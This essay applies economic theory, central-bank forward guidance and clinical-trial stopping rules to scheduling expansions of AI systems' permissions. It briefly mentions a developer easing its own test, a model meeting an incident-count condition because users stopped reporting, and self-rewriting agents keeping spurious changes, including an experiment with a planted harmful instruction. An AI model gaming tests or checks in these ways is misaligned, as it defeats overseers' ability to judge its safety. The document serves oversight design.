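If adoption is reversible, even a pessimist may want to go ahead. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 45 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 per period. Adopting it for one period loses 0.35 on average. But that period shows whether AI is harmful, so society keeps it for a second period only if it is safe. If a gain next period counts for 0.9 of a gain today, the second period adds 0.9 × 0.55 × 1, or about 0.5, on average, which is more than the 0.35 lost in the first.

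In Gans's reversible case, the best first step is to adopt fully or not at all, because a small trial reveals little. Partial adoption can be best only when society can't reverse it. In the example above, the same assumption about learning makes starting with 70 percent of users the best first step, which is much larger than a cautious pilot.

Gans's conclusion is weaker for the most serious risks. In his model, full adoption reveals any harm within one period, and in the reversible case the harm stops as soon as society stops using AI. He has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he associates catastrophic risk mostly with future systems of a different kind. A government that took three years to act on a known harm would lose much of the benefit of learning early.

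Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, asks when a single company should install AI for its own use. The company can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying early captures only part of the technology's later improvement, so greater uncertainty favours holding back. Suppose installation costs 10 and next year's technology is equally likely to be worth 16 or 8. A company that waits will install only in the good case, where it gains 6, so its average gain is 3. If the technology will be worth 20 or 4 instead, the mean is still 12, but the average gain from waiting rises to 5. The value of deploying now depends only on the mean, so it doesn't change.

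Tewari's model shows that a company might hold back purely for profit. A pilot is better than waiting only if learning to prepare its data and redesign its work is worth more to the company than the pilot costs. Such a pilot does not test whether the system is harmful, so its success is not evidence of safety. The model also leaves out competition and harm to outsiders.

These results support treating some expansions of an AI system's permissions differently from others. Wider supervised use of a model that runs on the developer's own computers is close to Gans's reversible case, at least where the likely harms are modest and quick to appear. Releasing the model's weights is closer to the problem in Acemoglu and Lensman, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. Even then, delaying the release helps only if someone tests the model in the meantime.

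### Freedom below a cap

Leaving a decision open has option value because the decider can use later evidence, but it also creates a risk of time inconsistency, where the decider later abandons a plan that was best at the outset. Two papers work out the best compromise for a decider who will later know something nobody else can check and will be tempted to misuse any freedom.

*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a central bank in this position. If the bank knew nothing that the public didn't, the standard theory would give it no discretion, because a rule could use the same information. If the bank alone learns each year how much inflation would do the least harm, it should act on what it knows, but it could also claim every year that the economy needs extra stimulus. Under certain conditions, the best arrangement is to let the bank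 choose any inflation rate up to a cap, which it may not exceed whatever reasons it gives.

In the benchmark case of the paper's 2003 version, society's loss is half the square of unemployment plus half the square of the gap between actual inflation and the least harmful rate. Suppose the least harmful rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between −4 and 4 percent, and unemployment is 1.5 percent when inflation matches expectations.

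| Arrangement | Inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 0 | 3.79 |
| Free choice | −0.5 to 3.5, averaging 1.5 | 3.58 |
| Free choice below a cap of 1 percent | −1 to 1, averaging 0.5 | 3.00 |

This cap binds in half of all years. It also helps in the other half, because the public expects less inflation, which gives the bank less reason to create it. The best cap falls as the bank's temptation to create inflation grows. If unemployment without surprises were 4 percent or more in this example, the bank should have no discretion at all.

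The result holds only under several conditions. The bank must share society's aims, apart from the temptation to create surprise inflation. Each year's private information must be independent of the previous year's, and a higher reading must always make more inflation desirable. The probabilities of the different readings must also satisfy a regularity condition, as they do when all readings are equally likely. Athey and colleagues give examples where this last condition fails and the best rule depends on what the bank did in the past. They also note that the cap should change with anything the public can observe.

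Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar answer for someone planning how much to save. Tomorrow this person will know how urgent their needs are but will also be tempted to overspend. Suppose the temptation makes them give future consumption only 0.8 of its proper weight. They will then treat a need of 1 as if it were 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. If real needs never exceed 1.5, a person whose need is above 1.2 will want to spend more than even the greatest real need would justify. Letting them choose freely in that range has no benefit, so the plan should set a minimum level of saving that rules out such spending.

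The best minimum is stricter still. If needs are evenly spread between 0.5 and 1.5, it binds everyone whose need is above 1. They all spend what a person without temptation would spend on a need of 1.25, the group's average. That is too little for those with the greatest needs and too much for those just above 1, but any looser limit would let too many of them overspend.

Amador and colleagues show that a minimum alone is the best rule if the probability of greater needs doesn't fall too steeply over the range where people choose freely. If it does, also forbidding some middling amounts of spending can improve the plan, because more people will then cut back than will spend extra. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of their results by showing that the best plan sometimes also makes the person waste money, which can deter people from claiming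 a need they don't have.

### What a cap would mean for permissions

Under a cap on permissions, a developer would decide case by case up to a stated level and could grant nothing beyond it. For example, the developer might be free to choose how many people can use a supervised agent but not to let the agent run AI research unsupervised. A cap prevents only granting too much, which makes sense if that is the main temptation. A developer that grants too little loses revenue, so it already has a reason to correct the mistake.

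The closest model is probably one that Amador and colleagues sketch for government budgets. In it, citizens value public spending, the government values it even more, and only the government knows how useful it will be this year. Under these conditions, their results support a limit on spending. If we replace the government with a developer and spending with permission steps, the model allows for a lasting conflict of interest, which the central bank model does not.

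But neither theorem establishes that AI permissions should have a cap. Both assume that the decision-maker knows the relevant facts exactly. A developer may know more than a regulator about its new model and still not know whether the model is safe, in which case the freedom to act on its own knowledge is worth little. Both theorems also treat the choice as a single quantity, whereas permissions differ in kind, and a cap on one kind may lead a developer to expand another. A system that is dangerous this month is likely to be dangerous next month, which violates Athey and colleagues' assumption that periods are independent. Irreversible harm also changes every later decision.

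Whoever sets a cap also has to know roughly how often exceptional cases will arise. Amador and colleagues show that the best plan can depend heavily on this when needs have no upper limit. Suppose very large needs follow a power law, so that the chance of a need greater than some size is inversely proportional to that size raised to a fixed power. With the temptation of 0.8 used above, the best plan removes all freedom if the power is 5 or more and imposes no limit if it is less than 5. Nobody has measured the benefits of future AI permissions well enough to know which case applies.

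Both theorems also assume that nobody can check what the decider claims to know, but outsiders can check at least part of a developer's safety evidence, at some cost. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* finds that if an audit is cheap enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause. The decider chooses freely up to the cap and, when the cap is restrictive enough, can request an audit and then take whatever action the audited facts justify. Under such a rule, a developer could exceed its permission cap once an outside audit had confirmed the case for doing so. In Halac and Yared's model an audit reveals the truth, but a real audit can pass an AI system that should fail.

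## Promising a date or a condition: the record of central banks

People often understand a rule differently from how its writers meant it. Central banks have had this problem repeatedly since 2008, when several began to announce future interest rate decisions, either tying them to a date or a condition or describing them in deliberately vague terms.

Forward guidance is a central bank's public statement about its future interest rates. In a slump, the central bank normally cuts its short-term rate to make borrowing cheaper, but once that rate is near zero, it has little left to cut. But a firm taking out a five-year loan cares about rates over all five years. If the central bank convinces people that its rate will stay near zero for longer than they expected, longer loans become cheaper today.

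### A forecast or a promise

Suppose a central bank announces in 2012 that it expects rates to stay near zero until late 2014. It may be forecasting that the economy will be weak until then, or promising to hold rates down until then even if the economy recovers sooner. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Campbell, Evans et al., 2012) calls the forecast "Delphic", after the oracle at Delphi, and the promise "Odyssean", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song.

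A central bank's promise to keep interest rates low during a recovery encourages firms to invest, while a forecast of two more bad years may put them off. Campbell and colleagues found that professional forecasters treated the US Federal Reserve's statements partly as news about the economy. Between 1994 and 2007, when a statement unexpectedly pointed to higher rates, forecasters lowered their predictions for unemployment and raised those for inflation. Higher rates should raise unemployment and lower inflation, so the forecasters had apparently concluded that the Fed had encouraging information about the economy.

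Only the Odyssean kind is a precommitment. As with the promise in the inflation game, the bank is tempted to break it, here by raising rates once the recovery arrives, and only its reputation binds it. In practice, banks have mostly avoided saying outright which kind they were offering. The Fed named "late 2014" in January 2012, and Campbell and colleagues thought its words could be read either way. They wrote as outsiders, although one of them, Evans, attended the Fed's rate-setting meetings.

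### The Federal Reserve moves from dates to thresholds

The Fed cut its rate to between 0 and 0.25 percent in December 2008 and said the rate would probably stay there "for some time", which became "an extended period" in March 2009. In August 2011 it named a date, saying it expected to keep rates exceptionally low "at least through mid-2013". Three of the ten voters dissented because they preferred the old wording, according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2011). The recovery was slow, and the Fed moved the date to late 2014 in January 2012 and to mid-2015 that September. The Federal Reserve's *Timelines of Policy Actions and Communications* dates the first increase to December 2015.

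The Fed therefore never raised rates before a date it had named. All three dates set the earliest time for an increase, so the Fed could postpone it without breaking its word. But each date's reliability depended on the Fed's forecast, and the public had to wait for the next meeting to learn whether the Fed still believed that forecast. ForexLive reported from the minutes of the September 2012 meeting that many officials wanted to name economic conditions instead, partly because markets could then adjust their expectations automatically as new data came in.

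The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2012) also record officials' concerns about conditions. Some worried that people would mistake a threshold for a trigger and expect a rate rise as soon as the economy reached it. Others thought that naming one or two numbers would hide how many other factors the committee considered. Officials had to decide whether to use actual or projected figures, and whether to add other indicators that could justify moving before the threshold or long after it.

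In December 2012 the Fed adopted thresholds for keeping interest rates near zero. It expected to keep them there at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead, and people's long-term inflation expectations remained stable. The Federal Reserve (2012) said these thresholds were consistent with the date it had given earlier and that it would also consider other information.

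ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Changes Interest Rate Policy Linking to Wider Data Range* (2014) reported that unemployment then fell faster than officials had predicted. Janet Yellen, the new Fed chair, told lawmakers that the unemployment rate alone was not an adequate gauge of the economy's health. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it can fall without anyone finding a job. If 8 people in a workforce of 100 are unemployed and 2 of them give up looking, the rate drops from 8 percent to 6 out of 98, or 6.1 percent, which is below the Fed's threshold even though the same 92 people are working.

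In December 2013 the Fed said that rates would probably stay low "well past" the point where unemployment fell below 6.5 percent. It dropped that threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was close to it, and said that its policy intentions had not changed (Federal Reserve, 2014). The first rate rise came 21 months later. The discarded date of mid-2015 was a better guide to that rise than the condition that replaced it. I wouldn't conclude much from this, since the Fed had kept enough discretion under both to act when it liked.

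### The Bank of England's 7 percent

The Bank of England announced a similar threshold in August 2013, when unemployment was about 7.8 percent. It would not consider raising its rate from 0.5 percent until unemployment had fallen to 7 percent. It also attached three "knockouts", which worked as escape clauses. According to the Office for Budget Responsibility's *Forward guidance by the Monetary Policy Committee* (2013), the guidance would lapse in any of these cases:

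- Inflation 18 to 24 months ahead was more likely than not to be 2.5 percent or higher.
- Medium-term inflation expectations were no longer well anchored.
- Low rates were endangering financial stability.

Neither the threshold nor the knockouts committed the Bank to a rate rise. The Bank of England's *BoE provides explicit guidance regarding the future conduct of monetary policy* (2013) states that breaching a knockout would create "no presumption" of an immediate increase. The Bank had promised only not to raise rates while unemployment stayed above the threshold and none of the three knockouts was breached, and otherwise it would decide case by case.

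The Bank expected unemployment to take about three years to fall to 7 percent. The economy had grown by almost 1 percent in the first half of 2013, but the Bank of England (2013) thought this was too slow to take up much of the slack left by the recession. Unemployment nevertheless fell below 7 percent in early 2014. Output per worker was barely rising, so employers had hired many more people than the Bank thought such modest growth would require.

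Economics Online's *Forward guidance* notes that the Bank was careful to call 7 percent a threshold rather than a trigger. In February 2014 the Bank updated the policy with looser wording about the economy's spare capacity, and it kept Bank Rate at 0.5 percent until August 2016, when it cut the rate. The condition was therefore met more than two years before the rate changed, and by the Bank's own later judgment, raising the rate automatically at 7 percent would have been a mistake. Households that expected higher mortgage payments at 7 percent had learned little about when their payments would rise.

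### Australia and "2024"

The Reserve Bank of Australia combined a condition with a date. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it cut its rate to 0.25 percent and said it would not raise the rate until it was confident that inflation would stay within its target band of 2 to 3 percent. It also announced a target of 0.25 percent for the yield on three-year government bonds, and was prepared to buy enough of them to hold the yield there. In November 2020 it lowered both the rate and the yield target to 0.1 percent and said it did not expect to raise rates for at least three years. From February 2021 it said it did not expect to raise them "until 2024 at the earliest".

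Formally, this was a conditional schedule with a forecast attached. The governor insisted that month, "I haven't pledged anything". But the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concedes that the date came to dominate public understanding, because a year is easier to remember than a set of economic conditions. The bond target made this worse because the Bank had moved it to a bond maturing in April 2024, and each defence of the target looked like a defence of the date.

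The economy recovered much faster than the Bank had expected. On 27 October 2021, new figures showed inflation of 3 percent, or 2.1 percent on the underlying measure. Traders waited to see whether the Bank would buy bonds to defend its target, but it did not. Between late Thursday morning and Friday's close, the yield rose from 0.24 to 0.77 percent. The Bank abandoned the target on 2 November and raised its policy rate in May 2022, about twenty months before 2024.

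The Board judged that inflation had met the condition by then. The Bank had followed its own rule, but many Australians still thought it had broken a promise. Anyone who had taken out a variable-rate mortgage relying on the 2024 date now faced higher payments. The Bank acknowledges "considerable reputational damage".

Its reviews trace much of the trouble to a one-sided view of the risks. The Board had reasoned that it could adjust its policy if the economy did well, but would have few tools left if it did badly. This is a sensible use of option value, except that it assumes a change of policy does little harm, which was no longer true once borrowers and investors had relied on 2024. The Board considered explaining the uncertainty more fully, but feared that this would "muddy" the message that support would continue.

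The Reserve Bank of Australia had also not planned how to end its yield target. Its *Review of the Yield Target* says the Board agrees that it should have discussed beforehand what to do if the target rapidly lost credibility. Ending the target would have been much easier in August and September 2021, when the yield was close to zero, well below the target, and the Bank did not need to defend it. By late October, the Bank had days to choose between buying bonds to defend a policy it would probably drop and letting the yield rise above the target before it had ended the policy.

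The condition also had faults. The Bank pointed to wages to explain what it meant for inflation to be "sustainably" in the band, and the governor mentioned wage growth above 3 percent. Many commentators took this for a wage target, and some thought the Bank raised rates late because it was waiting for wage data. The Bank now thinks it should have promised only to hold rates until inflation was within the band, which would have left it free to wait longer. Both measures of inflation were inside the band by October 2021, so this simpler rule would have allowed an increase about six months earlier.

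In ordinary times, the Bank now prefers to give short-term guidance in general terms, or none. In an emergency, it would favour stating a condition and be cautious about giving a date, and any date should be close. The Bank is fairly kind to itself when it judges its own conduct as a problem of communication. Stating the condition more clearly would have made people less angry in May 2022, but it would not have made the forecast more accurate.

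### A comparison across countries

Three episodes are too few to show which form of guidance people generally believe. In *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* (2019), Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues looked for a pattern in the guidance of six central banks between 2000 and 2016, using only periods when the policy rate was at or below 1 percent.

They started from the idea that if investors believe a bank will hold its rate steady, news about the economy should matter less to them. For each release of figures such as unemployment or retail sales, the researchers measured the surprise, meaning the gap between the published figure and what the market had expected. They then recorded how far the yield on two-year government bonds moved in the hour before and the hour after. In simplified form, they estimated

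change in yield = constant + (*b* + *g*) × surprise

where *b* is the usual response to news without guidance and *g* is the difference that a given type of guidance makes. Guidance that investors believe should make *g* negative. As a second measure, the researchers checked how widely professional forecasters disagreed about interest rates three months ahead.

| Type of guidance | Response of bond yields to news | Disagreement among forecasters |
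|---|---|---|
| Date more than 18 months away | Falls by about three quarters | Falls by about half |
| Date 18 months away or less | Rises | No clear change |
| Economic condition | Falls by more than three quarters | Falls by about a third |
| Open-ended wording | No clear change | No clear change |

The result for near dates is strange, since a promise of stable rates for a year should not make investors more nervous. Ehrmann and colleagues suggest that investors normally learn from market prices, which pool what many people privately know. After an announcement, investors rely less on their own information, so prices reveal less. A weak announcement may not make up for that lost information, although a strong one more than does. Campbell (2019), in *Comment on "Can more public information raise uncertainty?"*, advises caution about the finding. The effect also disappeared in later data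 from periods when central banks were buying bonds.

The rest of the table also needs some caution, because only the United States and Sweden used distant dates, and most of those observations are American. The researchers say they can't fully separate the effect of a type of guidance from the effect of the country that used it. Perhaps investors believed the distant dates because they came from the Fed. The sample was also too small to test whether people trust a bank less after it revises its date, which is the most important question for anyone planning to announce a series of permission steps.

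A muted response to news also doesn't mean that the guidance was good. In this study, a date scores well if investors stop reacting to economic data, but they should react if the date is wrong. By this measure, investors' complete belief in "2024" would have looked like a success through most of 2021, even though the date proved wrong.

### Easy to check, easy to get wrong

A promised date is useful to the public because it is easy to check, which also makes it dangerous for the bank. Anyone can see whether a bank has raised rates before 2024, without knowing any economics. But the bank has to predict, years ahead, everything that will affect the decision, and it gets no credit for having mentioned the uncertainty.

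If a central bank ties its promise to a condition, an early recovery ends the wait early without breaking the promise. But the bank still has to choose something measurable to stand for what it cares about, and the two can diverge. The Fed and the Bank of England both cared about slack in the economy and chose unemployment as the measure, which fell for reasons they had not expected. Adding more indicators may help with this, but the Australian experience with wages suggests that people then find the condition harder to follow and focus on whichever number they remember.

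Vague wording avoids both problems because it commits the central bank to very little. The Fed used "an extended period" for more than two years, and nobody could have shown that it had broken its word. Ehrmann and colleagues found that such wording had little effect on markets. They also cite a survey in which academics strongly preferred conditions, while the heads of central banks, who would have to keep the promise, preferred open-ended guidance, the form that is hardest to break.

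### How much carries over to AI permissions

Forward guidance works only by changing other people's expectations, so the Fed's 2011 statement would have achieved nothing if nobody had listened. A schedule for expanding an AI system's permissions mainly has to restrain the developer that wrote it, and it can do this even if no outsider has read it. Evidence about bond yields is therefore of little use in judging whether a developer would keep to its schedule, except where customers or investors act on an expected expansion before it happens.

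The evidence that people can mistake a forecast for a promise is more useful. Suppose a developer says that its agent may work unsupervised once it passes a certain test, "which we expect in March". Customers will probably remember March. If the agent fails and the developer refuses permission, the developer will have followed its own rule but will appear to have broken a promise, much as the Reserve Bank did in 2022. Unlike the bank, the developer could avoid the embarrassment by making the test easier. It would do better to leave out the forecast, or to say "not before March" if that is all it means.

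The distinction between a threshold and a trigger also applies to AI permissions, and I think it is the most valuable lesson in this record. When unemployment reached 7 percent for unexpected reasons, the Bank of England could look at the rest of the economy and keep waiting. Under a permission schedule written the same way, a model would have to pass the test before the step could be considered, but passing wouldn't guarantee it. If passing granted the step automatically, a model could get it for the wrong reason. For example, a model could meet a condition of fewer than five reported incidents a month because users had stopped bothering to report them.

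Developers have revised their published commitments, and some of those revisions may be as defensible as the Fed's decision to drop its 6.5 percent unemployment threshold. But outsiders have less reason to trust a developer's revisions, because the developer may earn more by relaxing a condition and often runs the test itself. A central bank doesn't profit from changing its guidance, and the unemployment figures it relies on come from a separate statistical office.

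Mistakes about interest rates are also easier to correct. The Reserve Bank of Australia followed its first increase with one twice as large a month later. A developer that has released a model's weights after a misleading test result cannot take them back.

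## How repeated testing produces false passes: lessons from clinical trials

A developer that ties a permission step to a test usually sees some results before the test is finished. It can stop and take the step if they look good, or collect more data and look again if they don't. Statisticians call this optional stopping, and it makes a false pass more likely even if nobody tampers with the results. Medical researchers have dealt with the problem for decades, because patients join a trial over several years and doctors can't ignore early results.

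### Why extra looks cause errors

Suppose a trial compares two treatments that work equally well. Researchers divide the difference between the two groups by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce, and call the result *z*. In a 5 percent test, they declare one treatment better if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance in 5 percent of such trials. But that figure holds only if they test once. If they test repeatedly as the data come in and stop the first time *z* crosses either limit, their chance of wrongly declaring one treatment better rises above 5 percent.

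Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the size of this effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, lists the error rates for a 5 percent test repeated at equal intervals:

| Number of looks | Chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five tests on five separate sets of patients would produce at least one false positive about 23 percent of the time. The rate for five looks at one growing set is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so *z* changes less from one look to the next. But *z* never settles completely, so researchers who could add patients and test forever would be certain to find a false difference eventually.

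Pocock illustrates the problem with a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma, in which the results were analysed five times. At the first analysis, tumours had shrunk in 45 percent of patients on three drugs and 21 percent of those on two. At the third, the figures were 47 and 45 percent. At the fifth, they were 53 and 34 percent, which gives a *z* of about 2.06. A researcher using the ordinary 5 percent test would have concluded that three drugs were better. After allowing for the five analyses, Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive". Few researchers made this allowance at the time. In a survey of cancer trials from the early 1970s, 33 of 40 investigators had looked at their results during the trial, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

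### Stricter boundaries

The remedy is to set a stopping boundary in advance, which is the level of evidence at which researchers stop the trial. Pocock proposed using the same boundary at every look at the data and making it strict enough to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. With five looks, each test must use a significance level of 1.58 percent, which corresponds to a *z* of 2.41. With ten looks, each must use a level of roughly 1 percent.

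O'Brien and Fleming proposed in 1979 to start with a very strict boundary and relax it as data accumulate. For five looks, the boundary at look *k* is

*z* = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

| Look | Ordinary 5% test | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Overall error rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |

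The trial stops at the first look only if *z* is beyond 4.56, which chance alone would produce about five times in a million. Because the early boundaries are so strict, the last one can be barely stricter than that of an ordinary test. A trial that finishes with a *z* of 2.2 succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but fails under Pocock's. The early looks therefore add little to the size of the trial. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports a simulation in which adding one early look with this kind of boundary raised the maximum sample by 0.4 to 3.8 percent.

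DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim analysis*, give another reason to be strict early on. The first patients to join a trial may not resemble later ones, and with few deaths or recoveries to count, the two groups may still differ by chance. Both concerns apply to AI systems. A developer's first test users are often its own staff or keen customers, whose experience may be a poor guide to that of later users.

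### When the dates won't hold

McPherson recommended in 1974 that researchers specify in the trial's plan how many times they would look at the data and when, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Fixing this schedule in advance proved awkward in practice. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial gave 3,837 heart attack patients either propranolol or a placebo and used O'Brien and Fleming's stopping boundaries with seven planned looks. At the sixth look, *z* was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the organisers stopped the trial almost a year early.

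The boundaries assumed that equal numbers of deaths would occur between looks, but the monitoring board had met on calendar dates. Critics also asked what the board would have done if it had wanted an extra meeting between the fifth look and the sixth. Lan and DeMets responded by treating the 5 percent error rate as an allowance to spend. Before the trial, researchers choose a curve that fixes how much of the allowance they may have spent by the time a given share of the data is in. A curve that closely imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries is

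allowance spent = 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√*t*)

where *t* is the share of the expected data collected so far and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. A second curve imitates Pocock's boundaries.

| Share of data collected | Spent, O'Brien–Fleming type | Spent, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.009% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.56% | 3.1% |
| 75% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

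If a committee first looks when half the expected deaths have occurred, the O'Brien–Fleming curve lets it test at the 0.56 percent level, which puts the boundary at 2.77. If it has already looked at the quarter mark, it has used 0.009 percent and has about 0.55 percent left for the second look. Nobody has to fix the number or dates of the looks in advance. A developer whose testing schedule keeps slipping could do the same by committing to a total number of test cases and a curve.

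However, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains, the guarantee holds only if the timing of looks doesn't depend on the results. A committee that calls an extra meeting because *z* is close to the boundary breaks this condition. DeMets and Lan report that this raises the error rate very little with the usual curves, even if the committee more than doubles the frequency of its looks when it sees a strong trend. With a badly chosen curve, somebody determined to abuse the method could double the error rate.

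### Harm, benefit and the monitoring committee

Researchers often require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Ashby and Machin (1993), in *Stopping rules, interim analyses and data monitoring committees*, describe a potential conflict between patients about to enter a trial, who may get the treatment that seems to be doing worse, and everyone else, who needs a reasonably definite answer. There is a good case for continuing if the new treatment seems to be doing better, because the result has to convince doctors elsewhere to change what they do, but the case is much weaker if the treatment seems to be killing people. According to a 1967 American report on the conduct of heart trials, researchers shouldn't continue a trial long enough to prove harm, or even long enough for a harmful trend to become unlikely to reverse.

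*Statistical analysis plan for the Alveolar Recruitment for Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* illustrates the difference with a trial of two ways to ventilate patients with acute lung failure. At either of two early looks, the new method would count as clearly harmful if it increased deaths by an amount that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. At the first look, after a third of the patients, an O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have required a difference that would arise by chance only about 1 time in 2,000. The same asymmetry makes sense for an AI system already in use, since a developer can suspend a permission on evidence too weak to justify granting one.

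Most large trials give these decisions to a monitoring committee that is independent of the sponsor and alone sees the results as they accumulate. Secrecy matters because, as Pocock warned, investigators who see an interesting but inconclusive difference may change how they behave for the rest of the trial. Some committees work without a formal boundary. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART) after stroke*, the plan asked the committee to look for "proof beyond reasonable doubt", which it took to mean a *z* of about 3. At that threshold, even ten looks would keep the overall false-positive rate below 3 percent, so the organisers saw no need to fix a schedule.

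Committees that have stopping boundaries sometimes depart from them, and DeMets and Lan give several reasons. A drug might delay the onset of AIDS by enough to cross the boundary while deaths trend higher among the patients taking it. Side effects can justify stopping when the main outcome shows no clear effect, as happened in the Coronary Drug Project. Another trial may also settle the question first. A committee can also decide differently for different groups of patients. In May 2022 the committee overseeing *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* recommended ending recruitment among patients who needed little or no help with breathing, because of safety concerns, but encouraged the trial to continue among those on ventilators.

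A committee that continues a trial after *z* has crossed the boundary makes a false claim of benefit less likely. One that stops before *z* reaches the boundary can't claim a significant benefit. For AI permissions, this supports treating a test as a threshold, as the Bank of England treated 7 percent unemployment. A reviewer can refuse a step after a pass without raising the rate of false passes, but a reviewer who approves a step after a near miss loses the test's guaranteed limit on that rate.

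### Do early stops exaggerate the benefit?

Boundaries limit how often researchers declare a benefit that doesn't exist, but they don't stop researchers from overestimating a real one. The effect measured when a trial crosses a boundary is probably too large, because a trial is most likely to cross when chance has made the treatment look better than it is.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 matching trials of the same 63 medical questions that had not, to estimate the exaggeration. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials found that a drug cut deaths by 20 percent, the stopped trials would typically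 have found a cut of about 43 percent. If the completed trials found no benefit, the stopped trials would typically have found a cut of 29 percent. The gap was widest in trials that had counted fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the researchers allowed for the number of events.

Several statisticians objected that the comparison creates much of this gap. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, pointed out that the trials had been grouped by their results. They compared this to running a trial, moving the patients who did well into the treatment group, and then announcing that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that leaving out the stopped trials would bias any overall estimate, because chance favoured the treatment less in the remaining trials. *A systematic survey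 of randomised trials that stopped early* cites a supporting calculation by Schou and Marschner. They found that trials that could have stopped early but didn't are typically biased by roughly 10 to 20 percent, and that an average including these and the stopped trials is "essentially unbiased".

Bassler and colleagues replied that the ratio was still 0.85 when they compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones. The two sides were partly answering different questions. The critics are right that early stopping needn't distort medical knowledge as a whole, because it adds little bias to an average over many trials. However, someone who has only the stopped trial will still tend to overestimate the benefit. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accept this, but argue that researchers should correct the estimate with existing methods rather than give up early stopping.

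A developer deciding on a permission step usually has only one round of testing and no similar rounds to average it with. If the developer stopped testing as soon as the system passed, the decision may well be right, but the measured failure rate is probably too low. It would be unwise to use that rate to decide the size of the next step.

### Evidence that anyone may check at any time

Even a spending curve requires an estimate of the total amount of data, and many AI tests have no planned end. A developer may monitor a deployed agent for as long as customers use it, or an agent may propose hundreds of changes to itself. E-values were designed for this situation. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) explains them as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis.

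The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and the amount held at any moment is the e-value. Each bet must be fair, or worse than fair, if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that a new version of a program is no better than the old one. Both versions attempt the same problems, and the gambler ignores any problem that both solve or both fail. On each remaining problem, the gambler stakes half the money on the new version. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the versions are equally good, wins and losses are equally likely, so the average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, which makes the bet fair.

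To keep the error rate at 5 percent, the gambler rejects the hypothesis when the money reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss along the way, it takes ten wins. The 5 percent limit holds however often someone checks, as a group of 100 gamblers shows. Each starts with 1 unit and leaves on reaching 20. If more than five of them reached 20 on average, the group would leave with more than the 100 units it brought on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, the chance that the e-value ever reaches 1 divided by the chosen error rate is no greater than that error rate.

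This freedom can make real benefits harder to detect. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials with 20 looks at the data. Under rules that ignored the repeated looks, a useless treatment was judged effective in 13 to 15 percent of trials. Among the rules that controlled this error, O'Brien–Fleming-type boundaries detected a real benefit 86.1 percent of the time and e-values 72.3 percent. Under continuous monitoring, e-values did better. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend the older boundaries when researchers know the schedule of looks, and e-values when unplanned looks are likely.

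### Changes that an agent makes to itself

Some AI agents improve by rewriting their own instructions, trying the new version on a small set of problems and keeping it if the score rises. Over hundreds of rounds, this amounts to repeated testing with no correction. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, replaced the rule "keep it if the score went up" with the half-stake bet described above. The agents were small language models answering school mathematics questions. They chose changes using 40 problems, and the researcher checked each accepted change on 120 problems the agents hadn't seen.

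In one experiment, the researcher planted a harmful instruction that the agent could remove, so exactly one large improvement was available. The simple rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of those brought no real improvement. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied randomly. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100 percent of them useless or harmful, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run.

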